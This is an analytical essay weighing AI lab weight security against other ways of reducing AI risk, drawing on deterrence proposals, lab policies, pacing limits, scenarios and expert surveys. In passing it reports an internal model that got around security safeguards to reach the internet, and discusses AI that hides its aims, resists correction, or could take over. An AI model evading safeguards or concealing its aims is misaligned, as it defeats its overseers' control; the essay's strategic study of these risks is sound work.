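Some people want models to be secure against terrorists but not against rival superpowers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which major states deter one another from using AI to seek dominance by threatening to disable any project that seems close to achieving it. States could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. "Sabotage" here means any attack that derails a project, even if it leaves the model unaltered.

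States can only carry out this threat if they can tell what their rivals are building and gain access to it. The proposal therefore relies on espionage and inspections. It recommends enough security to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who might leak a model for ideological reasons. According to the proposal, security against a superpower is implausible, and trying to achieve it would probably raise the risk of escalation. The proposal also argues that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them.

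Someone who accepts this would rank SL3 and perhaps SL4 highly but consider SL5 net harmful. They would also distinguish between defences. Limits on outgoing data keep a model from spreading but don't stop a rival from disrupting the project. Shielded rooms, hidden sites and strong protection against tampering make both spying and disruption harder.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents the same concern as a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. Rivals may keep pace with the project if they can spy on it, or attack it if they can't. The paper cites a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. On this view, no level of security fixes the problem, because the project itself creates it.

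Deterrence has its own weaknesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that labs may become very hard to hack or sabotage anyway, as AI finds and fixes flaws in their systems. States could then threaten one another only with missiles, and a state that wrongly believed a data centre was training a decisive model might fire on it and risk nuclear war. They also note that cyberattacks have seldom caused severe, targeted damage, even in wars between capable states. Threats against large data centres also could not stop better algorithms and chips from spreading, so deterrence would probably delay dangerous AI instead of preventing it.

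These objections give reasons both for and against stronger security. SL5 is more worrying if it leaves a rival no option but missiles. But if deterrence won't last long anyway, there is less reason to leave labs vulnerable to preserve it. A person's view of SL5 here should depend on how likely they think a rival is to respond to a closed project with force, and neither a war game nor an analogy with nuclear weapons can reliably estimate that.

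A leader could also offer rivals inspections as a substitute for successful spying. Without taking a project's weights, inspectors could confirm that it was obeying agreed limits. But deterrence requires more than reassurance, because a rival would still need some way to stop the project if inspectors found a violation.

### Guarding weights while sharing research

*ai 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI 2040 scenario, proposes a way to keep the benefits of weight security without increasing the reward for winning the race. It assumes that the United States and China have agreed to slow AI development and can check each other's use of computing power. Developers would protect their weights against states, but almost all of their algorithms, code and experiments would be public. The public could also buy computing time in the research data centres and study the newest models there.

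If all research were public, a company could gain little by racing to find a better algorithm, because its competitors would see it immediately. The plan gives the example of designs that would let a model reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers think it would be a shame to lose readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to work on such designs in case a rival does. With public research, a company would know whether anyone else was working on them, and would have to share any advantage it found.

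The plan's very rough guesses are that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this arrangement, 47% if governments published only filtered reports, and 14% if researchers lived and worked inside sealed sites. The extra leaks would help secret projects that ignored the agreement. The plan accepts this on the grounds that badly designed regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects, and that SL5 protection for algorithms would be incredibly difficult anyway.

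The plan caps data leaving the research centres at about one megabyte per second, but this limit alone would not be enough to protect the weights, because a thief who had the whole connection could copy them out in a few weeks. The plan would also auction the capacity and publish a copy of everything that leaves, so a thief would have to hide the weights inside data that anyone could examine.

For someone worried mainly about racing, this arrangement has a clear advantage over keeping everything secret, because it makes rivals' progress visible and removes much of the reward for secret research, while still denying thieves a finished model. But it depends on an agreement between the two governments. A company that published its algorithms without one would give away part of its lead and get no promise of restraint in return.

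### A rival that advances by stealing

If a rival makes most of its progress by stealing, the leader may be able to slow down and lose almost none of its lead. A rival that copies each new model soon after it appears will stay close behind however fast the leader goes, so going faster doesn't increase the lead. The leader can slow to the speed the rival could reach without stealing, and the rival still won't overtake it.

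Suppose the leader could build a dangerous model in 12 months at full speed, and the rival, working alone at a quarter of that speed, would need 48. If security is weak and the leader works at full speed, the rival steals the model and both have it after about a year. If the leader slows to the rival's speed, neither has it for four years. Slowing down delays the model by three years, and the leader gives up almost no lead, because theft would have left it with almost none.

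With strong security, the leader could build the model in the first year and keep it from the rival for the next three. The rival would get the model after four years either way. The leader could spend those three years studying the dangerous model itself, and may learn more than it would from studying weaker ones. But a reckless leader could also use the model after one year, with no rival close enough to make that seem pointless.

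Matching the rival's speed works only under narrow conditions. Other companies in the leader's country would have to slow down too, or one of them would take the lead. The rival's own research would also have to be slow. At three quarters of the leader's speed, the rival would need only 16 months on its own, so matching it would gain four months instead of 36. And if the rival stole a model that could do AI research, its research would speed up and the leader would have less room to slow down.

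There isn't good evidence that Chinese developers are in this position. They have distilled American models on a large scale, but nobody has publicly confirmed that they have stolen a frontier model's weights, and they do a lot of capable research of their own.

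## Whether the leader would spend a secure lead on safety

Most arguments for protecting a lead assume that the leader would use it to slow down or do safety work instead of pulling further ahead. For that to reduce risk, the leader has to notice that its model may be dangerous, be willing to slow down, be able to do so without a rival overtaking it, and use the time well. The first three conditions determine s in the formula, the share of protected months that go to safety. The fourth affects v, the reduction in risk from each of those months.

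Someone who gives each of the four an independent 70% chance should put the chance of a useful slowdown at only 24%. A protected lead of 12 months would then yield, on average, about three months of safety work. Strong doubt about any one of the four would bring both figures close to zero.

### How much time different plans assume

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes five situations, ordered by how much political will there is to deal with misaligned AI. Less political will means less time for safety work. The last column of the table below adds what lab security would contribute in each situation.

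| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What security contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Keeps outsiders and cheats from restarting the race with a stolen model |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Protects a long lead from rival states |
| C | A leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Protects a short lead, if the defences are ready in time |
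| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Whatever the team can manage | Mainly limits the number of other holders |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Only limits the number of other holders |

Security protects the most time under Plan B, where a single theft by a rival state could end a lead of one to three years. The government could also help with staff vetting and intelligence, which would make SL5 easier to achieve.

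Under Plan C, the same theft takes away between two and nine months of the company's lead. Greenblatt expects the company would otherwise use that time for a fast and possibly "janky" handoff, in which it passes further work to AI systems it has barely had time to check. If the company needed six months to switch on SL5, it could use up most of its lead before it was protected, so it would do better with weaker defences that were already running.

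Plan D weakens the usual case for security the most. If the safety team gets 5% of the company's research computing, six protected months give it as much computing as the whole company uses in about nine days. Preventing theft still keeps the model from people who have no safety team, and this benefit is included in the formula under h, the harm from extra holders. But security rules that keep the team away from the newest model could stop the only serious safety work in the company.

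Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Taken at face value, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A removes 0.68 points of risk. A political campaign that moved three points would then reduce risk about as much as a security programme that removed two points of risk. This comparison probably overstates the campaign's effect, because a world that manages Plan A would be safer in other ways too. The figures are also one researcher's guesses. Greenblatt favoured working mainly on Plans C and D, where a company's staff and leaders matter most.

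### Whether a lab would recognise the danger

A lab may never get a clear signal that it is time to slow down. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was supposed to provide one. It set capability thresholds in advance and required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft for any model that crossed one. Anthropic hoped that crossing a threshold would also help persuade other companies and governments to act.

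When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy in February, it admitted that the thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

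In this case Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway and called the burden reasonable. The burden would be much greater if the doubt were about whether a model could automate the lab's own research, because the lab might have to give up months of progress over an ambiguous test result.

Accidents give clearer warnings. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he wanted the industry to slow down for two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and the fact that AI had started to speed up its own development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. So a leader can change its mind after a visible failure, but a model that hid its aims would give no such warning.

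### What the companies have promised

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separated what the company would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. The stricter measures went on the industry's list. For its own part, Anthropic promised to publish:

- a roadmap of safety and security goals, which it would grade itself on in public but which were not hard commitments;
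- a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with review by outside experts in some circumstances.

The security goals included researching unconventional ways to protect its systems and keeping complete records of AI development, which an AI would search for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders.

Anthropic explained the change partly by citing RAND's doubts that a company could reach SL5 alone. It could have defined its own top levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose. It also said that government action on AI safety had been slow and that policymakers in Washington had come to care more about competitiveness.

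Supporters of the change argue that rigid promises about a fast-moving technology can commit a company to the wrong measures, which staff then follow exactly while more useful work waits. They also doubt that any lab could protect its weights from states within about two years without pausing development or doing something equally drastic. They think a pause by one company might achieve little if the rest carried on. Without strong evidence of danger, it might even look like a false alarm and make later warnings less believable.

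These are good reasons not to promise a pause, but they also make the policy weak evidence that Anthropic would choose to pause. A company that removes a commitment when it becomes too hard to keep unless rivals do the same has shown that its behaviour depends on those rivals. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 policies had similar exceptions.

If a company won't slow down because its rivals are close, a longer protected lead might make it more willing to. In the formula, m, the months of lead that a theft would erase, and s would then rise together, so treating s as fixed would understate the value of security. But weight security protects a lead only against thieves. OpenAI and Google don't need to steal from Anthropic to keep up with it, so even perfect security would leave Anthropic with the same domestic competitors.

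Amodei's proposals fit this pattern. His September essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, coordination between companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Amodei said some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Leaders of some of the other largest AI companies soon joined the call for a slowdown, as Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).

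### What slowing down has cost so far

Some companies have since gone beyond statements and delayed training. In September, OpenAI held off training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It plans to use the time to improve its security and its models' alignment.

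*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

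This is the best evidence so far that a leading company will give up some of its lead, partly to improve security. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because a delay to pretraining need not stop the company from improving its existing models or preparing a better training run. Anthropic's shares also rose 15.9% that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. We can't yet tell what the company would do if caution required a large sacrifice.

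Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Waiting gives up the extra research the model would have made possible in that time. If the model would make research 25% faster, the loss is three and a half days of work at the old pace. If it would make research five times as fast, the loss is 56 days. So the company gives up little by following the rule now, but would give up much more as AI took over the research, which is when it would be most tempted to drop the rule.

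In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that it sometimes doesn't. He objects more to Anthropic's strategy of trying to lead the field in the hope that others will copy its safety practices. He argues that this also makes them race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

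Meanwhile, development has sped up. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to 2022, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so this is only one view of progress. Still, it fits METR's finding that Anthropic was moving at about twice its historical pace. The companies started to call for a slowdown while they were speeding up, and a six-week delay doesn't reverse that acceleration.

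### Whether a leader would use the time well

A leader that slows down also needs useful safety work to do. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong by studying today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, v is higher than it was in 2023, and so is the value of protecting a lead.

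Preparation can make the months of a lead more useful. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* advises an imaginary safety-minded developer called Magma to devote most of its safety resources to preparing for the period when AI speeds up research. Its three priorities are raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI systems, and preparing extreme security. On this view, using a lead well includes preparing security early. Detailed plans for the period are still at an early stage. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises one such plan for a responsible company under Plan C, which its writers call a very rough draft.

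People also disagree about what counts as using the time well. Lotz mentions reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Someone who thinks such a handover would itself be the catastrophe would give a low v to months a lab spent preparing for it, however carefully.

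### Limits that several labs could share

Since the leading American labs are so close together, any one of them can slow down only briefly before another takes its place. If the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of full speed, while its rival continues at full speed, the lead lasts:

T = L ÷ (1 − r)

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a sense of what r might be. It proposes slowing AI down by moving computing power from research on more capable models to other uses, such as serving customers. In its example, the share that goes to capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%. If research speed is proportional to computing power, the leader slows to about 30% of full speed. A six-month lead then lasts 8.6 months, and a two-month lead lasts just under three. A theft on the first day would eliminate either lead. But if every American lab slowed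 down equally, none would lose ground to the others. They could then spend their shared lead over China, though that lead would be only as safe as the least secure lab.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. To support the idea, he published the data on OpenAI's models, even though the data helps competitors see where the company stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing it despite the real disadvantage to the company.

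On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded with the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He said he was eager to work on shared measures and wrote that, given how uncertain alignment is, developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. The second disclosure quickly followed the first, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes labs can coordinate, but neither company has yet agreed to a limit.

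Kaplan points out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to do things like solve science problems and write code. So a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model. The scores also aren't directly comparable between companies. Models predict text one chunk, or token, at a time, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, with a total score of 700, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 per token and the one that splits it into 1,400 scores 0.50.

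*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that such a limit would be good but worse than other ways to slow down, partly because developers could game it. Computing power is harder to hide but needs close checking. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log all its work in a database and publish the totals. They think the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

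Anthropic has started to report some of this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Such figures would be much better evidence about s than essays or policies if outsiders could check them, because a funder could then see whether a lab with a growing lead was moving computing power to safety or using it to get further ahead.

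### Why secrecy could waste a secure lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters whose timelines shortened this autumn, argues that a leader working in secret would probably use its lead badly. His argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) runs as follows:

1. Companies already have new capabilities for roughly three to nine months before they announce them. They would keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) secret for longer, for fear of a public backlash, of competitors and of being shut down.
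2. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the AI was aligned, and a similarly small group would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.
3. These people would be in a hurry, and AI would be doing much of the work. They would probably miss at least one failure of the kind where the AI tries to stop people from noticing and correcting it.
4. The most likely result is a misaligned AI that its developers believe is aligned.
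5. If the AI turned out to be aligned after all, the same small group could use it to take over the US government, or to protect themselves from the consequences of their earlier decisions.

In this story, the security measures that keep spies out could also help hide the project from Congress, the courts and the public. Kokotajlo expects the company's leaders to bring in the president, perhaps by asking for help to keep the technology from China. If an employee later warned the public, a president who had joined the project might see that person as a traitor instead of a whistleblower.

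Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would start a race that someone careless or power-hungry would win. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also decided he had underrated the danger of concentrated power, since even well-meaning people might be tempted to abuse it.

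If he is right, anyone who assumes a secure leader will be careful has overestimated both s and v. The leader is less likely to slow down because fewer people can raise the alarm, and each month of safety work achieves less because fewer people can check it. The cost term, c, should also include any added chance that the leader seizes power.

### Protecting weights while publishing the rest

Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the newest systems can do and to be able to criticise the people making the decisions, without companies publishing their weights, so that terrorists still can't get them. Under his proposal, companies would publish their best internal test results and a safety case, a document explaining why they think they are not endangering the public. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model in internal use. He expects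 this to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

So much outside access would make the weights somewhat easier to steal. In the earlier example of a lab running 1,000 conversations at once, a thief needed about 32 years to smuggle out the weights. If 10,000 researchers each held one conversation at a time, the thief would need just over three years. That is still longer than most leads, so a lab with good limits on outgoing data could probably accept the extra risk.

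Distillation is a bigger problem, because rivals could pose as alignment researchers to get access to unreleased models. Genuine researchers would also want to read the step-by-step reasoning that labs hide from distillers, since it is one place where signs of misalignment might appear. The lab would have to vet the people who saw this reasoning, so it would probably give access to far fewer than 10,000.

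Kokotajlo accepts that publishing more would let bad actors learn some things sooner, but thinks people exaggerate this downside. He may be too confident that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. OpenAI's response to the Navier–Stokes rumours suggests that news about a rival can at least change what a company works on.

A commenter on his post doubted that openness would spread power. On this view, whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent AI has all the power, whether or not the public knows. If the developers informed the president, the president would end up in control. If they tried to set up a democratic process, the government would probably take it over, or the process would produce a nearly random result, because nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity.

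The objection gives strong reason to doubt that transparency alone will produce a fair outcome, but less reason to doubt that seizing power is harder while others are watching. Congress, the courts and rival companies can't oppose a project they don't know about, so Kokotajlo's compromise seems better than full secrecy. The compromise needs good weight security, because a lab can't safely tell the world how powerful its model is if anyone can then steal it.

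Companies have so far adopted only small parts of it. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who see much more than the public does. But the public has to rely on what the evaluators are allowed to report, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

### A verified slowdown instead of a single leader

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario that tries to avoid relying on one leader's good character. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country checks the other's computing power, so neither has to trust the other's word. The agreement provides time for safety work, so no company has to choose between safety and its lead.

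The plan makes research public but keeps weights secret, so it still needs lab security. The agreement limits what a thief could do with a stolen model, because running it on a large scale would take computing power that inspectors might find. But the defences would have to hold for much longer than a single leader's would. If the risk stays constant, defences with an 80% chance of stopping a state for two years have only a 33% chance of stopping it for ten. The two governments would have to keep improving the defences, or make theft risky enough that few would try.

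The main objection in the discussion of the plan is that it leaves researchers free to share ideas. Someone might discover and publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres and guarding the weights of existing models would then achieve nothing, because anyone could train a new model. The commenter who raised this wanted governments to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and to make sharing it a serious crime.

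Others replied that the plan does try to slow the discovery of better methods. One estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power, which the agreement would control. Another said secrecy could make cheating easier, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a better method, each could use it without the other finding out. One of the plan's authors said that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to a stricter version if it had enough political support.

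How a security budget should be spent depends on which side is right. Someone who expects a breakthrough that needs little computing power should care far more about protecting algorithmic insights than weights, and may prefer to stop the research altogether. The scenario includes a longer delay, called Plan S, which one of its authors thinks might be better than Plan A. Someone who expects progress to keep depending on huge data centres can accept open research and concentrate on protecting the weights.

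Even supporters of the plan have to consider what happens if the treaty fails. One commenter interprets the plan to mean that the treaty will eventually collapse and the two countries will go back to racing. By then the models could be far more capable than today's. A lab that had relaxed its security because inspectors were upholding the treaty would have the most to lose when it collapsed, and no time to rebuild its defences.

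## How the beliefs combine to raise or lower the ranking

Changing one belief can change lab security's rank a lot or hardly at all, depending on a person's other beliefs. The following cases show this by putting numbers into the formula, V = p × d × (m × s × v + h) − c. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

Take someone who thinks theft has a 60% chance of succeeding (p), and that a security programme would remove 30% of that chance (d). A theft would erase six months of lead (m). The leader would have spent a quarter of that time on safety (s), and each month so spent would cut catastrophic risk by one percentage point (v). Extra holders of the model would add half a point of risk (h), and the programme's side effects would add 0.1 points (c). The programme then removes 0.26 points of risk:

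0.6 × 0.3 × (6 × 0.25 × 1 + 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.26

If devoting the same money and staff to alignment research or a treaty campaign would remove 0.2 points, security ranks only slightly higher.

### Changing one belief at a time

Each row of the table changes one belief and keeps the others at their starting values. The last column gives the value of that belief at which security ties with the rival use of the resources.

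| Belief | Start | Less favourable to security | V | More favourable to security | V | Tie at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of theft | 60% | 20% | 0.02 | 90% | 0.44 | 50% |
| d, share of that chance removed | 30% | 5% | −0.04 | 60% | 0.62 | 25% |
| m, months of lead erased | 6 | 2 | 0.08 | 12 | 0.53 | 4.7 |
| s, share of lead spent on safety | 25% | 0% | −0.01 | 75% | 0.80 | 19% |
| v, points of risk cut per month | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
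| h, points of harm from extra holders | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| c, points of risk added by side effects | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

The programme does slightly more harm than good if the leader would spend none of its lead on safety, or if a state can beat nearly all the defences. If a theft would erase only two months of the lead, the programme still reduces risk, but less than half as much as the alternative use of the money.

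Security starts only slightly ahead, so any one of the seven beliefs can put it behind. Two people could therefore agree on six of them and still rank security differently. If the alternative were much better, worth 0.6 points, security would start well behind, and only the favourable values of d and s would put it ahead.

### Pairs that reinforce or cancel each other

People's beliefs tend to come in groups. Someone who changes their timelines, for instance, will usually change both p and d.

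| Two beliefs | V with only the first | V with only the second | V with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft is likelier (p = 90%), and defences arrive too late to stop much (d = 10%) | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| A month of safety work achieves little (v = 0.2), and the leader spends most of its lead on safety (s = 75%) | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| The lead is long (m = 12), and the leader spends half of it on safety (s = 50%) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
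| The leader spends nothing on safety (s = 0), and extra holders are very dangerous (h = 2) | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Defences stop most thefts (d = 60%), and strict rules slow safety research (c = 0.4) | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.32 |

The first row describes many people with short timelines. A greater threat of theft would normally add 0.18 points to the value of security, but it adds only 0.06 if the defences will be late, so these people should look for measures that work sooner. If keeping the weights on a few monitored systems removed 20% of the risk of theft and had side effects of only 0.05 points, it would be worth 0.31 points.

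Government help could also make defences work sooner. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* suggests that if timelines are short, government action, including major improvements to security, may be the main way left to get a good outcome. The commenter also acknowledges that governments may not act in time.

*What AI companies should do* takes a middle position, arguing that labs don't yet need to run security strong enough to stop top-priority state operations but should be able to switch it on quickly. It recommended that labs have this option before 2027, on the grounds that AI that massively speeds up research might arrive as early as that year. Labs will miss that date, since the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

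The second row combines a technical view of alignment with a leader willing to wait. Waiting helps much less here, because nobody knows what to do with the time. Even a leader that spent its whole lead on safety would bring V to only 0.21. But if a treaty extended the lead to 24 months and the leader spent three quarters of it on safety, V would be 0.64. So someone who is pessimistic about alignment can still rank security highly if they expect governments to make the lead much longer.

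A long lead and a leader willing to slow down reinforce each other. Either change alone adds 0.27 points, but together they add 0.81. They may also occur together, if a company is more willing to slow down when its rivals are far behind.

In the fourth row, the two changes cancel out. Someone who expects the leader to race ahead regardless, but is very worried about who else might get the model, values the programme at 0.26, the same as the person in the starting case. However, the first person would want more of the effort to go into stopping criminals and small states.

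The programme in the last row resembles a push for SL5. It removes slightly more risk than the original programme, but if it takes twice the resources, it removes only 0.16 points per unit, less than the rival use. The second unit adds only 0.06 points to the reduction. A funder with these beliefs should pay for the modest programme, then put the next unit into alignment research or a treaty campaign.

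### Which uncertainties matter most

Over the ranges in the first table, V changes most with s, the share of the lead spent on safety, and next most with d, the share of theft risk the programme removes. Those ranges are invented, so a better reason to focus on s and d is that the evidence on both is thin. Companies have so far delayed training by weeks, and RAND's experts couldn't agree on whether anything would stop the best attackers.

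Of the two, d matters to more people. Anyone who thinks a theft would do serious harm has to care about d, while s matters only to those who also think the lead is worth having and safety work can succeed.

An uncertainty is worth resolving only if the answer could change what someone does. A person who is unsure whether h is 0.3 or 0.7 would value the programme at 0.22 or 0.30. Both are above 0.2, so learning the answer wouldn't change their decision.

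By contrast, someone who thinks d is equally likely to be 5% or 55% would fund the programme, because its average value of 0.26 exceeds the rival use's 0.2. If they could first find out which figure was right, they would fund security only if the defences worked (d = 55%), which would be worth 0.56, and otherwise choose the rival use. The average would rise to 0.38, so finding out is worth up to 0.12 points, nearly half the programme's average value.

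One commenter on Ladish and Heim's essay similarly argues that the possibility of securing AI development is an untested hypothesis, and that it should be tested because failure would rule out many plans for alignment. The result would be useful even to someone who expects failure.

### Why an average can rank security higher than most worldviews do

Most people aren't certain of any one worldview, so they have to combine several. Someone might give equal weight to these five:

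- The leader spends nothing on safety (V = −0.01).
- A state beats most defences (−0.04).
- A theft erases only two months of lead (0.08).
- Safety work achieves little each month (0.04).
- The lead is long and the leader spends half of it on safety (1.07).

Security ranks below a rival use worth 0.2 under four of the five worldviews, but its average value is 0.23, which ranks it ahead. The programme is worth so much under the last worldview that it makes up for achieving almost nothing under the others. Anyone who gives that worldview a probability above about 17%, and splits the rest equally, should fund security even though they think it will probably turn out to be the worse choice.

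Averaging each belief first and then applying the formula gives a different answer. Across the five worldviews, the lead averages 6.4 months and d averages 25%. With these and the other averages, V is only 0.18. This method loses the connection between the long lead and the willing leader, so it is safer to work out the value under each worldview and then average the results.

The result depends heavily on one worldview. If the programme were worth less than 0.93 in that worldview, instead of 1.07, security would fall behind again. The value of the alternatives may also vary by worldview, so anyone who averages over worldviews for security has to do the same for them. If alignment research were worth 0.05 where safety work achieves little, 0.5 where the leader has time to use it, and 0.2 elsewhere, its average would be 0.23, the same as security's.

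### What the 2026 agenda for AI security puts first

In expert surveys, too, a minority with strong views can decide the ranking. In the field-wide agenda by Gekker and colleagues, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first for importance. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. With a panel of ten, a project that everyone rated 4 would score 10, while one that three members rated 5 and seven rated 3 would score almost 31.

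The deterrence strategy scored 46.89. On this scale, between 41% and 52% of its raters must have given it the top mark. Their opinions also varied more than opinions about the average project. This scoring makes sense if a 5 means ten times as important as a 4, as the researchers intended, but it makes the exact order unreliable. One person changing a 4 to a 5 would add at least six points to a project's score, and fewer than 12 points separate first place from tenth.

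Deterrence could appeal to people who disagree about whether defences work, because a credible threat of sanctions might dissuade a state from stealing a model even if the lab's defences couldn't stop it. But the threat does little against a thief that expects to remain unidentified, so deterrence still requires labs to be good at detecting theft.

The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by the effort required, and then by the number of existing projects plus one. Seven other experts estimated the effort. An open hub of security resources ranked first at 2.29, although its importance score was 8.75. Confidential computing scored 42.73 for importance but 0.02 for cost-effectiveness.

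This doesn't mean a funder should keep funding resource hubs. One good hub may be enough, while confidential computing could absorb a lot more work. Dividing by the number of existing projects also counts a small project the same as a large one. Methods for auditing AI companies' security may be a better choice because they scored well on both importance (36.83) and cost-effectiveness (1.74). Their cost-effectiveness score was the second highest, but the published top ten leaves them out because the researchers listed them under importance instead.

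*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a summary by Irregular, the security company behind much of the work, says that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest, and that no single organisation can take them all on.

### How experts rank security against other safety work

A comparison that includes other safety work comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 responded. Respondents chose areas they knew well and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5:

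- Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage (importance).
- About $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress (tractability).

The researchers multiplied the two averages to rank the 76 areas that had enough ratings. The table shows some of the results.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | People rating importance |
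|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 23 | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Weight security and key management | 31 | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Debate, an alignment method in which AIs argue before a judge | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Data centre security | 34 | 4.14 | 3.43 | 7 |
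| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting models to reveal what they know) | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

Respondents rated security almost as important as the top areas, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Access control had the largest gap between importance and tractability of any area. Weight security still ranked just above debate, an alignment research area. Respondents also disagreed strongly about data centre security, which had the third-highest variance in the survey.

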